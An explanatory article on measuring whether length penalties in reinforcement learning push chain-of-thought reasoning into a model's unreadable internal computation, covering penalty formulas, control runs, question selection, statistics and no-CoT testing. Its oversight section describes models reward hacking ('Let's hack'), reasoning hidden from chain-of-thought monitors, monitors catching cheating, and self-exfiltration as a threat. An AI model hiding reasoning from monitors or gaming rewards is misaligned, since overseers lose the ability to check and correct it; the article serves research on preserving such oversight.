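# Measuring whether shorter chain-of-thought has moved reasoning inside the model

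## What it means for reasoning to move inside the model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. Researchers call this written work the model's chain-of-thought, or CoT. Developers can train a model to write less of it, and sometimes the model still gets just as many questions right. The model may simply have dropped padding from its reasoning. Or migration may have occurred, meaning that the model still carries out reasoning steps it used to write down, but now does so in the network's internal computation, where nobody can read them.

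The difference matters mostly because people, and automated systems working for them, read CoTs to check what a model is doing. It is also harder to detect than it sounds, because the obvious measure, CoT length, can be the same either way.

### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes pieces of longer ones. To produce one token, the network does a forward pass: it runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes.

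Within a forward pass, information moves from early layers to late ones and never back. Each layer can draw on every earlier position in the text at once, so the network can do a large amount of work in parallel. But the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, when each needs the result of the one before. Early layers can use a result formed in the late layers only if the model outputs it as a token and reads it back in with the text. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the CoT as working memory. The argument covers transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

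Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much a model can do in one pass by counting the operations in the longest chain of simple steps, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. A single layer uses many of these operations. The formula for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm appears because a network can add numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one total remains. Doubling the length of the prompt therefore adds only eight sequential operations to the limit, while writing a token allows a whole new pass that can start from the last result.

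*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without a CoT. It can't even determine whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a CoT that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input helps substantially on sequential problems.

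These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't settle whether a particular model has to write down a particular three-step sum. In practice, performance seems to decline as problems get longer, without a sharp cutoff. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early result on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model. On synthetic problems made by chaining simple text operations, its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. Models can sometimes solve short problems in a single pass, and these are the problems where reasoning can move inside the model.

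Developers want shorter reasoning because every token requires a forward pass. A model that uses 3,000 tokens when 300 would be enough costs roughly ten times as much to run, and the user waits about ten times as long. Developers respond with length pressure, meaning any training signal that rewards shorter reasoning. They usually apply it in reinforcement learning, where the model tries many answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward is reduced based on the number of tokens written, though the formula varies. If the reward depends only on the final answer and the token count, it is the same however the text got shorter.

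### Four ways a solution can get shorter

Take a school-level word problem. A theatre has 17 rows of 24 seats, 129 of the seats are out of use, and a ticket costs 6 dollars. How much does the theatre take when it sells every usable seat? Before any length pressure, a model might write this:

"There are 17 rows and each row has 24 seats, so there are 17 × 24 = 408 seats. Let me double-check: 17 × 24 = 408, yes. 129 seats are out of use, so 408 − 129 = 279 seats are usable. So we have 279 usable seats. Each ticket costs 6 dollars, so the theatre takes 279 × 6 = 1,674 dollars."

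After training, the same model might write any of the following.

| What changed | What the model now writes |
|---|---|
| It drops the repetition | There are 17 × 24 = 408 seats. 408 − 129 = 279 are usable. 279 × 6 = 1,674 dollars. |
| It writes the same steps more tersely | 17×24=408, −129=279, ×6=1674 |
| It does a step internally (migration) | There are 279 usable seats, and at 6 dollars each they bring in 1,674 dollars. |
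| It loses a step | There are 408 seats, and at 6 dollars each they bring in 2,448 dollars. |

By a rough count, the original is 80 or 90 tokens long and each short version is 15 to 30. The short versions would all look equally successful on a chart of average length. Only the version that opens with 279 usable seats shows migration, because to get that number the model had to multiply 17 by 24 and subtract 129 without writing out either step. The version that ends in 2,448 dollars is worded almost the same way, but in that one the model failed to subtract the broken seats.

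Checking the answers catches the lost step in this one problem, but it is less reliable over a whole test set. Suppose a model loses a step on 20 questions in a thousand, and the same training happens to fix its arithmetic on 20 others. Accuracy stays the same, so someone looking only at the totals would conclude that no steps were lost.

The categories are also hard to separate. If "Let me double-check", which looks like padding, leads the model to catch an error one time in fifty, then deleting it loses a step, and a small test won't show the loss. Terse notation keeps every step on the page, so it isn't migration, though it may still be harder to follow. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists compression of the CoT as one of three ways its test models had become harder to monitor. A model that saw this exact problem in training might also recall 279 without calculating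 anything, so a right answer with a missing step is good evidence of migration but not proof. A real model under length pressure probably does all of these things at once, in proportions that vary from question to question, so an investigator has to estimate how much of the shortening each one explains.

### What a model could do unwritten, and what it does

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the model has the capacity to reach 279 if it has to answer with no written working. The second is which steps it actually carries out without writing them down when it is free to write.

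How much reasoning a model does internally can change independently of how well it answers without a CoT. For example, a strong model could probably multiply 17 by 24 internally from the start, but wrote out the multiplication because worked solutions show such steps. Under a length penalty, it can stop writing the step and do it internally without learning anything new, so its accuracy without a CoT may not change. A model can also get better at answering without a CoT and still rely on the CoT as much as before whenever it has one. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that models answer better without a CoT when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and also after some changes of architecture. This ability can therefore improve for reasons unrelated to length pressure.

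A model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, but measuring that limit doesn't show how much unwritten reasoning the model actually does. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a version of the depth count that an outsider can work out before training begins. They designed it to ignore ordinary later training, including aggressive length penalties. Two checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) from the same length-penalised run will therefore normally have the same depth, even if more of the reasoning has moved inside the model. The measure is better suited to disputes about architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts one from September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra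 model to loop through layers repeatedly, which would let it think further per token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is a claim about how much unwritten reasoning Astra could do.

A model can also write out a step that its answer doesn't depend on. Suppose the model has settled on 1,674 before it writes a word, and then produces the full derivation. The derivation is post-hoc reasoning. It is correct and readable, but it played no part in producing the answer. Load-bearing reasoning is written reasoning that the final answer causally depends on. If someone changes the written 279 to 289 and the model goes on to answer 1,734, the number was load-bearing. If the model still answers 1,674 without comment, the number probably wasn't.

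One CoT can contain both kinds and may still leave out some of what shaped the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count a CoT as necessary only if the model would give the same answer with a probability below 0.01 without writing. This rules out answers the model had already reached before it started to write. They then varied single facts in the prompt and compared how often the model gave the answer with and without each fact. If a fact raises the rate from 40 to 50 per cent, it influenced at least a fifth of the answers given when it was present, since (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2. By this calculation, on a hard medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers for which the CoT was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent, but the models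 almost never mentioned either.

A model can move one reasoning step inside while still needing its chain of thought (CoT) for others. In an illustration from Bürger and colleagues, a model may need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in the diagnosis in a single pass. Migration therefore has to be assessed for particular steps, because showing that the CoT as a whole is necessary doesn't rule it out.

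### Why it matters for oversight

The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere argued for treating readable reasoning as a safety asset. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or look closer. It works better than one might expect. When models exploited a flaw in their training setup, their CoT often included explicit statements of intent, such as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well a reader of the CoT can detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

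Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works at all. The model can't do some tasks without thinking out loud, and on others it tends to think out loud even though it doesn't need to. The first reason is much stronger. The argument for it is roughly that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, take extended planning. Such planning takes more serial steps than one pass through the model allows, so some of it has to go through the text. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can read that text.

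The paper acknowledges that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Even on a hard task, a model might write only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. A length penalty is one thing that could lead a model to shortcut important steps, which would weaken its tendency to think out loud. The paper also warns that as models manage more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will force them to write it out.

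Some reasoning steps can move inside the model with little loss to safety. An overseer loses very little when a model stops writing out 17 × 24, but it would matter much more if an agent stopped writing out its decision to delete a log file. A length penalty can't selectively remove the arithmetic and keep the decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer CoTs are typically more monitorable, but that finding comes from studying model size and how much computation models use while answering. It doesn't show what happens to a model trained to be brief, and a model that only dropped its padding might be as easy to monitor as before.

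Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. They suggest that a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office. To act on the request, a developer needs tests that can tell whether a shorter CoT has only lost padding or whether reasoning has moved inside the model. Korbak and colleagues find existing tests inadequate because the usual tests of whether a CoT reflects the model's real reasoning don't separate what the model has to write from what it tends to write, and most use simple question answering. Their proposed remedies include testing how well models reason without writing, and altering a CoT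 to see whether the answer changes.

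## Setting up the comparison: checkpoints, levels of length pressure and controls

Measuring whether reasoning has moved inside the model requires several versions of one model that differ, as far as possible, only in the length pressure applied to them, because a single model with a short CoT provides no baseline. Investigators usually train copies of one starting model on the same problems with length penalties of different strengths, including zero. They save checkpoints along each run and give every checkpoint the same test questions.

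Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, built nearly this grid, though they wanted to make models cheaper to run and weren't testing whether reasoning had moved inside the model. They trained two small open reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, at five penalty strengths each (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) on 3,200 maths problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. They saved a checkpoint of the smaller model every 10 rounds, so five full runs give 50 checkpoints plus the starting model. They report a training time of about 20 hours on four to eight GPUs, which a university group can afford.

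The test conditions, including the prompt, the randomness setting and the maximum number of tokens, also have to stay fixed. If the token limit cuts off some of the starting model's long answers, a penalised model will score better just because it finishes in time. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding accuracy rose by 3.7 points after compression for this reason. The limit should be high enough that the starting model rarely reaches it.

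### Three ways to penalise length

The reinforcement learning here compares groups of answers to the same question, often eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A length penalty changes the scores within the group, so its effect depends on which answers' scores it separates and by how much.

Arora and Zanette's reward is

R = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)), with z = (L − μ) / s

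Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. L is the answer's length in tokens, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers to that question. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. With α below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long it is. The pressure to shorten continues however short the answers get, because some correct answers will be shorter than average unless all are equally long.

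Li and colleagues penalise length only on questions the model has mastered, meaning that every answer in the group is correct. Bakker and Anwar adapted their penalty and give it as one formula:

R = c − g · clip((L − L_med) / (L_max − L_med))

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, g is 1 if all the answers in the group are correct and 0 otherwise, and L_med and L_max are the group's median and maximum lengths. "Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Answers up to the median length lose nothing, and the longest loses a full point.

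The third design charges a flat price per token:

R = c − λ · L

The table gives the scores for two questions, each with three answers, all correct. The second question needs answers ten times as long.

| Lengths of the answers | Standardised length, α = 0.4 | Penalty only when all are correct | Flat price, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 300, 400 | 0.91, 0.80, 0.69 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
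| 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | 0.91, 0.80, 0.69 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, −2, −3 |

If length is penalised at the same rate on every question, every correct answer to the long question scores worse than an immediate wrong guess, which would get about 0. *ERR+* (2026) objects to absolute penalties on these grounds, since hard questions naturally need longer answers, and instead standardises length within each group. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) objects that standardising makes the reward less sensitive to actual length and the trade-off between brevity and accuracy hard to control. It instead adds a bonus of α / L^γ, which varies a lot among short answers and hardly at all among long ones.

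The choice of length penalty affects where to look for reasoning that has moved inside the model. A flat penalty per token pushes hardest on long problems, where the model is most likely to need its written steps, so some reasoning will probably be lost as well as any that moves inside. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a flat penalty as a baseline, with λ = 0.005 per token on a small Llama model. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 78 tokens per answer on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and got 54 per cent right, for an average reward of 0.54 − 0.005 × 78 = 0.15. A version of the same model trained to answer with no written reasoning got 21 per cent right. Even if it used five tokens to state each answer, its average reward would be about 0.19. On these figures, the model earns more reward by writing no reasoning at all, and accuracy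 did fall sharply during the run.

The mastery condition has nearly the opposite effect. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, all eight answers are correct in 0.9⁸ = 43 per cent of groups. At 50 per cent, that happens in about one group in 250. Almost all the pressure therefore falls on questions the model finds easy, which are plausibly the ones where it could do a step internally. A test set of only hard problems might miss migration under this reward.

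The standardised reward is probably the best choice for a purpose-built experiment, because it has one strength setting and never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. Someone checking a particular developer's model should use that developer's reward, because results may not carry over from one reward design to another.

Any of these designs can fail if the length penalty or the measurement covers only the CoT. Li and colleagues penalise the length of the whole response, including the final answer, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer. An investigator who counted only CoT tokens would then see a shorter CoT with steady accuracy and might conclude that the reasoning had moved inside the model, even though every step was still written out in the response.

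The other is a division in GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the strength setting, α. Arora and Zanette show this for rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer's normalized reward is (α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3, whatever α is. An experimenter who trains at four strength settings could therefore be applying the same length pressure in all four runs, without realizing it, on questions the model always gets right.

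Arora and Zanette omit the division. For questions where every sampled answer is correct, the same algebra cancels λ in the flat-penalty reward. It would also cancel any coefficient on Li and colleagues' penalty, which applies only to those questions. Li and colleagues instead vary the length pressure by changing the share of mastered questions in each training batch from 10 to 90 per cent.

### The run with no penalty

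A run at zero strength is needed because reinforcement learning can shorten the CoT even without a length penalty. Comparing each penalised model only with the model it started from would mix the effect of the penalty with the other effects of training. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with no length term. Its average response on seven maths benchmarks fell from 9,250 tokens to 5,998, while accuracy rose from 68.9 to 70.6 per cent. With a penalty based on fixed length limits, the average fell to 4,311 tokens. About two thirds of that shortening, 3,252 tokens out of 4,939, therefore happened without a penalty too. Arora and Zanette also saw shortening at α = 0. They suggest this happened because their starting models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too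 easy.

No-CoT accuracy can change in the same way. Training on thousands of maths problems changes weights that the model also uses when it answers immediately, so it may get better at arithmetic, or just at giving answers in the form the grader accepts. Suppose the starting model gets 30 per cent right without a CoT, and after 100 rounds the penalised model gets 41 per cent and the no-penalty control gets 36 per cent. Only 5 points of the penalised model's 11-point gain can be attributed to the penalty. Because both runs start from the same model, its score cancels out, and the comparison to report is between the penalised model and the control at the same round.

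The control has to match the penalised run in everything except the penalty, including the problems, their order, the learning rate and the number of answers per question. With Li and colleagues' method, it should also keep the same mix of mastered and unmastered questions, since the mix affects what the model learns. The penalised model unavoidably trains on fewer tokens in the same number of steps, because its answers are shorter. Matching the number of steps and reporting the token counts seems the most sensible compromise.

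Xie and colleagues compare their flat-penalty run at steps 30 and 50 with the model it started from, but the comparison includes no zero-penalty run. Their table therefore can't separate the penalty's effect on accuracy from that of the reinforcement learning, although the penalty is the likely cause of the loss.

### Comparing runs at equal compression

How much a given penalty strength shortens the chain-of-thought depends on the model, the questions and how long training lasts. If the run at α = 0.4 ends with higher no-CoT accuracy than the run at α = 0.1, a strong penalty may be especially good at moving reasoning inside the model. Or the stronger penalty may just have shortened the chain-of-thought further, in which case the weaker one would have reached the same accuracy with more training.

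The investigator can separate these by picking from each run the checkpoint whose CoTs are, say, 30 per cent shorter than the starting model's. If no-CoT accuracy is the same at those checkpoints, the amount of compression explains the result. If it differs, the strength or speed of the pressure matters as well. It may well differ, since Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The matched checkpoints will come from different points in training, so each must be compared with the control at the same step.

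The amount of compression also varies with the questions. At α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used 77 per cent fewer tokens than the no-penalty run on GSM8K, but only 22 per cent fewer on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians. Two models matched for length on one set could therefore differ widely on the other. Researchers should match models on the test questions themselves or on a separate set of the same kind, preferably using the ratio of lengths for each question, because a few very long answers can dominate an average.

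### Deleting sentences at random

Matching penalised models with each other doesn't show how much of the original text was useful. A simple baseline for that is to shorten the full reasoning at random. The investigator takes a CoT written by the no-penalty control and deletes random sentences until it is as long as the penalised model's CoT for the same question. The control is then given the shortened CoT and made to answer immediately. Averaging over several random deletions per question makes the result depend less on which sentences were removed.

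Suppose the control gets 85 per cent right with its full reasoning, and the penalised model gets 84 per cent with CoTs 40 per cent as long. If the control still gets 83 per cent from randomly thinned text, the original was so repetitive or unnecessary that keeping accuracy at this length is easy. If it gets 55 per cent, the penalised model has done better than random cutting. It may have kept the sentences that matter, or it may be doing the missing steps internally, but this baseline alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

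Blind deletion can leave the final answer in the text. The original solution to the theatre problem has five sentences, and there are ten ways to delete two of them. Six of the ten keep the last sentence, which contains the answer, 1,674, so the model only has to copy it. Both the thinned text and the penalised model's CoT should therefore stop before the final answer first appears. Text with missing sentences is also unlike anything the model normally reads, so some of the lost accuracy may come from confusion, which would make blind deletion look worse than it should.

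The closest published comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, whose system replaces short stretches of reasoning with internal vectors instead of deleting them. When the amount to replace was chosen at random, the model reached 35.2 per cent accuracy with 14.3 reasoning tokens on average. With a learned choice, the same model reached 50.6 per cent with 11.9 tokens, close to the 52.7 per cent it got by writing out all 23.8. On GSM-Hard, a harder set of word problems, accuracy was 17.3 per cent after random compression and 51.8 per cent when all the numbers stayed in the text. But the random version kept about 30 per cent of the original length and the other kept about 80 per cent, so much of that difference could be due to length alone.

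Length matching is also useful when training makes CoTs longer. Bakker and Anwar had trained a model to write more informative CoTs, which came out longer, and wanted to know whether length explained the improvement. They trained another copy with a reward for every CoT token, then chose checkpoints whose CoTs were about the same length, 233 tokens against 237. A monitor caught 3.9 per cent of the cheating by the model rewarded for length and 37.4 per cent by the model trained to write informative CoTs.

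### Choosing the questions

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey, reports that work on shortening CoTs commonly uses a handful of maths and coding benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. These are reasonable for measuring token use against accuracy. Testing whether reasoning has moved inside the model requires questions that the particular model tends to get right with a CoT and wrong without one, so the benchmarks need checking against that model.

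The room for no-CoT accuracy to rise varies widely between benchmarks. Xie and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to answer directly and another to reason first. On GSM8K the direct version got 38 per cent right and the reasoning version 82, which leaves plenty of room for no-CoT accuracy to rise. On MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the scores were 93 and 100 per cent, so migration could hardly show up in accuracy. Accuracy can also be too close to the floor to show migration. The smaller Llama model got 5 per cent of GSM-Hard right without reasoning, and at that level a model could learn to do one more step internally and still fail nearly every question. On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate, which is 25 per cent with four options.

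A workable rule of thumb is to choose problems on which the model initially scores between about 20 and 60 per cent without CoT and under 95 per cent with it. Including problems with different numbers of steps also helps, since migration is most likely to begin on short ones.

Filtering questions creates a bias of its own. Suppose the model answers each question once without a CoT, and the investigator keeps the ones it gets wrong. A question the model would get right 30 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of being kept. At the next checkpoint, the model will get about 30 per cent of such questions right even if its ability hasn't changed, so its score will seem to have risen from zero. The investigator can avoid this by choosing the questions with one set of answers and measuring the baseline with a fresh set.

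The test questions must not appear in the reinforcement learning data. Bakker and Anwar trained on GPQA-main, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested on GPQA-Diamond and two unrelated sets. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA-main, so anyone copying this setup must first remove the Diamond questions from the training data. Training questions that are similar to the test questions, but not identical, can also be a problem. Xie and colleagues mark two of their four test sets as overlapping with their model's training distribution.

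It is harder to rule out that the model saw the questions in its original training on internet text. As with the theatre problem, a remembered answer can be mistaken for migration. If the training data is available, searching it for matching text helps. Otherwise the investigator can write new versions with different numbers, such as 19 rows of 23 seats, and check whether no-CoT accuracy drops. The new numbers should be about as hard to work with as the old ones, or the drop will reflect harder arithmetic. Memorised answers can still distort the comparison when every checkpoint has memorised the same ones, because a length penalty may make the model more likely to answer from memory.

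### How many questions are enough

Measured accuracy varies partly with which questions are in the test. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For accuracy p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so with 500 questions and 50 per cent accuracy it is √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about 4.4 points either way.

The measured difference between two checkpoints includes the sampling error of both scores. If each checkpoint answered a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 × √2 = 3.2 points, and a difference under about 6 points could easily be chance. A true 6-point change would fall below that threshold about half the time, so a study planned to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change needs the true change to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.9 points.

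Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose the later checkpoint gains 60 questions out of 500 and loses 40, a net gain of 4 points. With b the share gained and c the share lost, the standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n) = √((0.12 + 0.08 − 0.0016)/500), or 2.0 points. The 4-point gain is now on the edge of significance, and separate sets would need about 1,260 questions each to give the same precision. The table assumes accuracy near 50 per cent and, in the last column, that a fifth of the questions change from right to wrong or the reverse.

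| Questions | Standard error of one accuracy | Detectable change, different questions | Detectable change, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | 9.1 points | 36 points | 23 points |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.6 points | 14 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 2.2 points | 8.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

A test with 500 shared questions is enough to detect a large shift in no-CoT accuracy, but would usually miss a shift of 2 or 3 points. With a small test set, researchers often sample many answers per question. Arora and Zanette took 10 for each AIME problem, and Li and colleagues took 32. This reduces the noise from the model's random choice of tokens, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. Arora and Zanette's 2-point drop on AIME at α = 0.2 amounts to six answers out of 300. With repeated samples, the right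 method is to calculate the change in success rate for each question, then the standard error of those changes across questions.

Comparing every penalty strength at every checkpoint also produces false positives. Four penalty strengths and ten checkpoints make 40 comparisons with the control, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two will look significant even if the penalty does nothing. It is better to choose the main comparison before training starts, for example the checkpoints at 30 per cent compression, and use the rest only to show the trend.

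None of these figures covers the variation between training runs. In Bakker and Anwar's coding experiment, four runs of one training method with different random seeds averaged a 34.0 per cent pass rate, with a standard error of 7.7 points. That implies a spread of about 15 points between runs. The spread for another method there was roughly 4 points, so it has to be measured for the method in use. If the budget allows only a few extra runs, repeating the no-penalty control and one penalised setting with new seeds is probably more useful than adding another penalty strength.

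## Measuring accuracy with and without written reasoning

The simplest test is to ask every checkpoint every question under two conditions. In the first, the model can write reasoning of any length before answering. In the second, it must answer immediately, and its accuracy is called no-CoT accuracy. The reasoning gap is the model's accuracy with a CoT minus its no-CoT accuracy.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both scores for a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model got 28 per cent right without a CoT and 43 per cent with one, a gap of 15 points. On easy school science questions it got 96 per cent either way. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, writing a CoT first lowered the score from 71 to 66 per cent,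 a gap of −5 points. The gap for a given model therefore depends on the set of questions.

If a length penalty has moved reasoning inside the model, accuracy without chain-of-thought will often rise, and the gap between it and accuracy with chain-of-thought will shrink. Testing accuracy without chain-of-thought takes little compute, since each answer is only a few tokens long. But the results can easily mislead, because models often write out reasoning anyway, and when they don't, they may answer badly just because they aren't used to answering directly.

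### Keeping the model silent

Researchers can tell a model to answer without writing out its reasoning, but strong models often ignore such instructions, particularly on harder problems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer immediately with just a number and no explanation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave similar instructions for arithmetic problems, but asked for some counting before the answer. In that study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still wrote out reasoning in about 60 per cent of its responses, and Opus 4.6 in about 90 per cent.

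Many reasoning models write their CoT before the visible answer, in a separate block with special markers at each end. An investigator can fill in this block beforehand with little or no reasoning, so that the model continues as if it had finished thinking. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this with an open reasoning model in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, putting only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" in the block. The model used between a fifth and a half of its usual tokens, but it still wrote a step-by-step solution in its answer, so its score doesn't measure no-CoT accuracy.

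Qwen3 models have a built-in "no-think" mode that works the same way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*) found that Qwen3-8B's no-think answers averaged 958 tokens on MATH-500 and 4,062 on AIME 2024. They also used another language model to classify the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models, and 92 to 100 per cent were classified as containing reasoning, depending on the model and the test.

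Answers produced in no-think mode can still contain written reasoning, so treating a no-think score as no-CoT accuracy could make it look as if much of the reasoning had moved inside the model when it had not. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning in no-think mode, and its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent. Over the same training, its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of words and phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

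To find the source of the gain, Zhu and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They restored the original model's values in the small part of the activations that best separates thinking mode from no-think mode, and three quarters of the gain disappeared. Similarly, Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, shifted the activations back along a single direction in nine checkpoints from several models and training methods, which removed between 42 and 79 per cent of each gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model resuming its usual thinking outside the thinking block. The rest isn't evidence that reasoning has moved inside the model either, because the models could still write out their working.

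A more reliable method is to write the beginning of the answer for the model. If the text already ends in "Answer:", the next token will nearly always be part of the answer. Baherwani and colleagues used this prefix to cut the share of Opus 4.5's responses that contained reasoning from 61 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. For a reasoning model, the investigator should insert an empty, closed reasoning block, add the prefix and cap the output at the length of the longest plausible answer. The grader should take the first number the model gives, because the model may write one number, then "wait", then a correction.

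Even without written reasoning, a model can do a little extra computation if its answer is more than one token long. An answer like 1,674 may take two or three tokens, and so two or three forward passes. Questions answered with a multiple-choice letter or a short number keep this effect small.

### Checking and scoring the answers

Researchers must decide how to handle responses in which the model wrote out its reasoning anyway. Baherwani and colleagues discarded them, but warn that this can inflate accuracy, because models tend to write out reasoning on harder problems, so the remaining responses are mostly to easier ones. For Opus 4.5, accuracy was 67.4 per cent after they discarded the 61 per cent of responses that contained reasoning. With the prefix, they had almost nothing to discard, and accuracy was 57.0 per cent.

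Measured no-CoT accuracy can change greatly depending on how the investigator scores responses that include written reasoning when they shouldn't. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, of which the model can answer 80 per cent without written reasoning, and 500 hard ones, of which it can answer 20 per cent. Its true no-CoT accuracy is 50 per cent. However, it writes out reasoning on a tenth of the easy questions and four fifths of the hard ones. Discarding those responses leaves 450 easy and 100 hard questions with 360 + 20 = 380 right answers, which gives an accuracy of 380/550, or 69 per cent. Counting them as wrong gives 380/1,000, or 38 per cent.

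How the investigator scores responses that break the no-reasoning instruction matters a good deal when comparing length-penalised checkpoints. A penalised model has been trained to be brief, so it will probably break the instruction less often. If it learned only to obey the instruction, its score would rise from 38 to 50 per cent when the investigator counts violations as wrong, and fall from 69 to 50 per cent when the investigator discards them. The violation rate should appear next to every no-CoT score. If it is more than a few per cent, or differs much between checkpoints, the comparison isn't very informative.

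Searching for words such as "wait" is a poor way to measure how often no-think answers contain reasoning. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used only 24 such words across all its no-think answers to AIME 2024, yet those answers averaged 4,677 tokens and the judge found reasoning in 98 per cent of them. Counting the tokens before the answer is simpler and more reliable.

Investigators can see every token an open model produces, but commercial models are harder to check. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting to turn reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, gave it 20 example questions with only their answers, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. There was still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned but the service relaying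 its responses left the reasoning out. The unusual set-up might also have lowered the model's performance.

The grader and the questions should be the same in both conditions. Unreadable answers are worth counting separately from wrong ones, since a model that gives the right number in the wrong format hasn't failed to reason. When the answer is a single letter, the investigator can read off the probability the model gives each option, as Lanham and colleagues did, so the score doesn't depend on which answer the software picks. The standard error of the accuracy gap should be calculated from the difference on each question, for the same reason as when comparing checkpoints.

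### Why the gap alone misleads

Many things can shrink the gap. The figures in this table are invented, and all are percentages except the gap, which is in points.

| Model | Accuracy with CoT | No-CoT accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Penalised run A | 80 | 45 | 35 |
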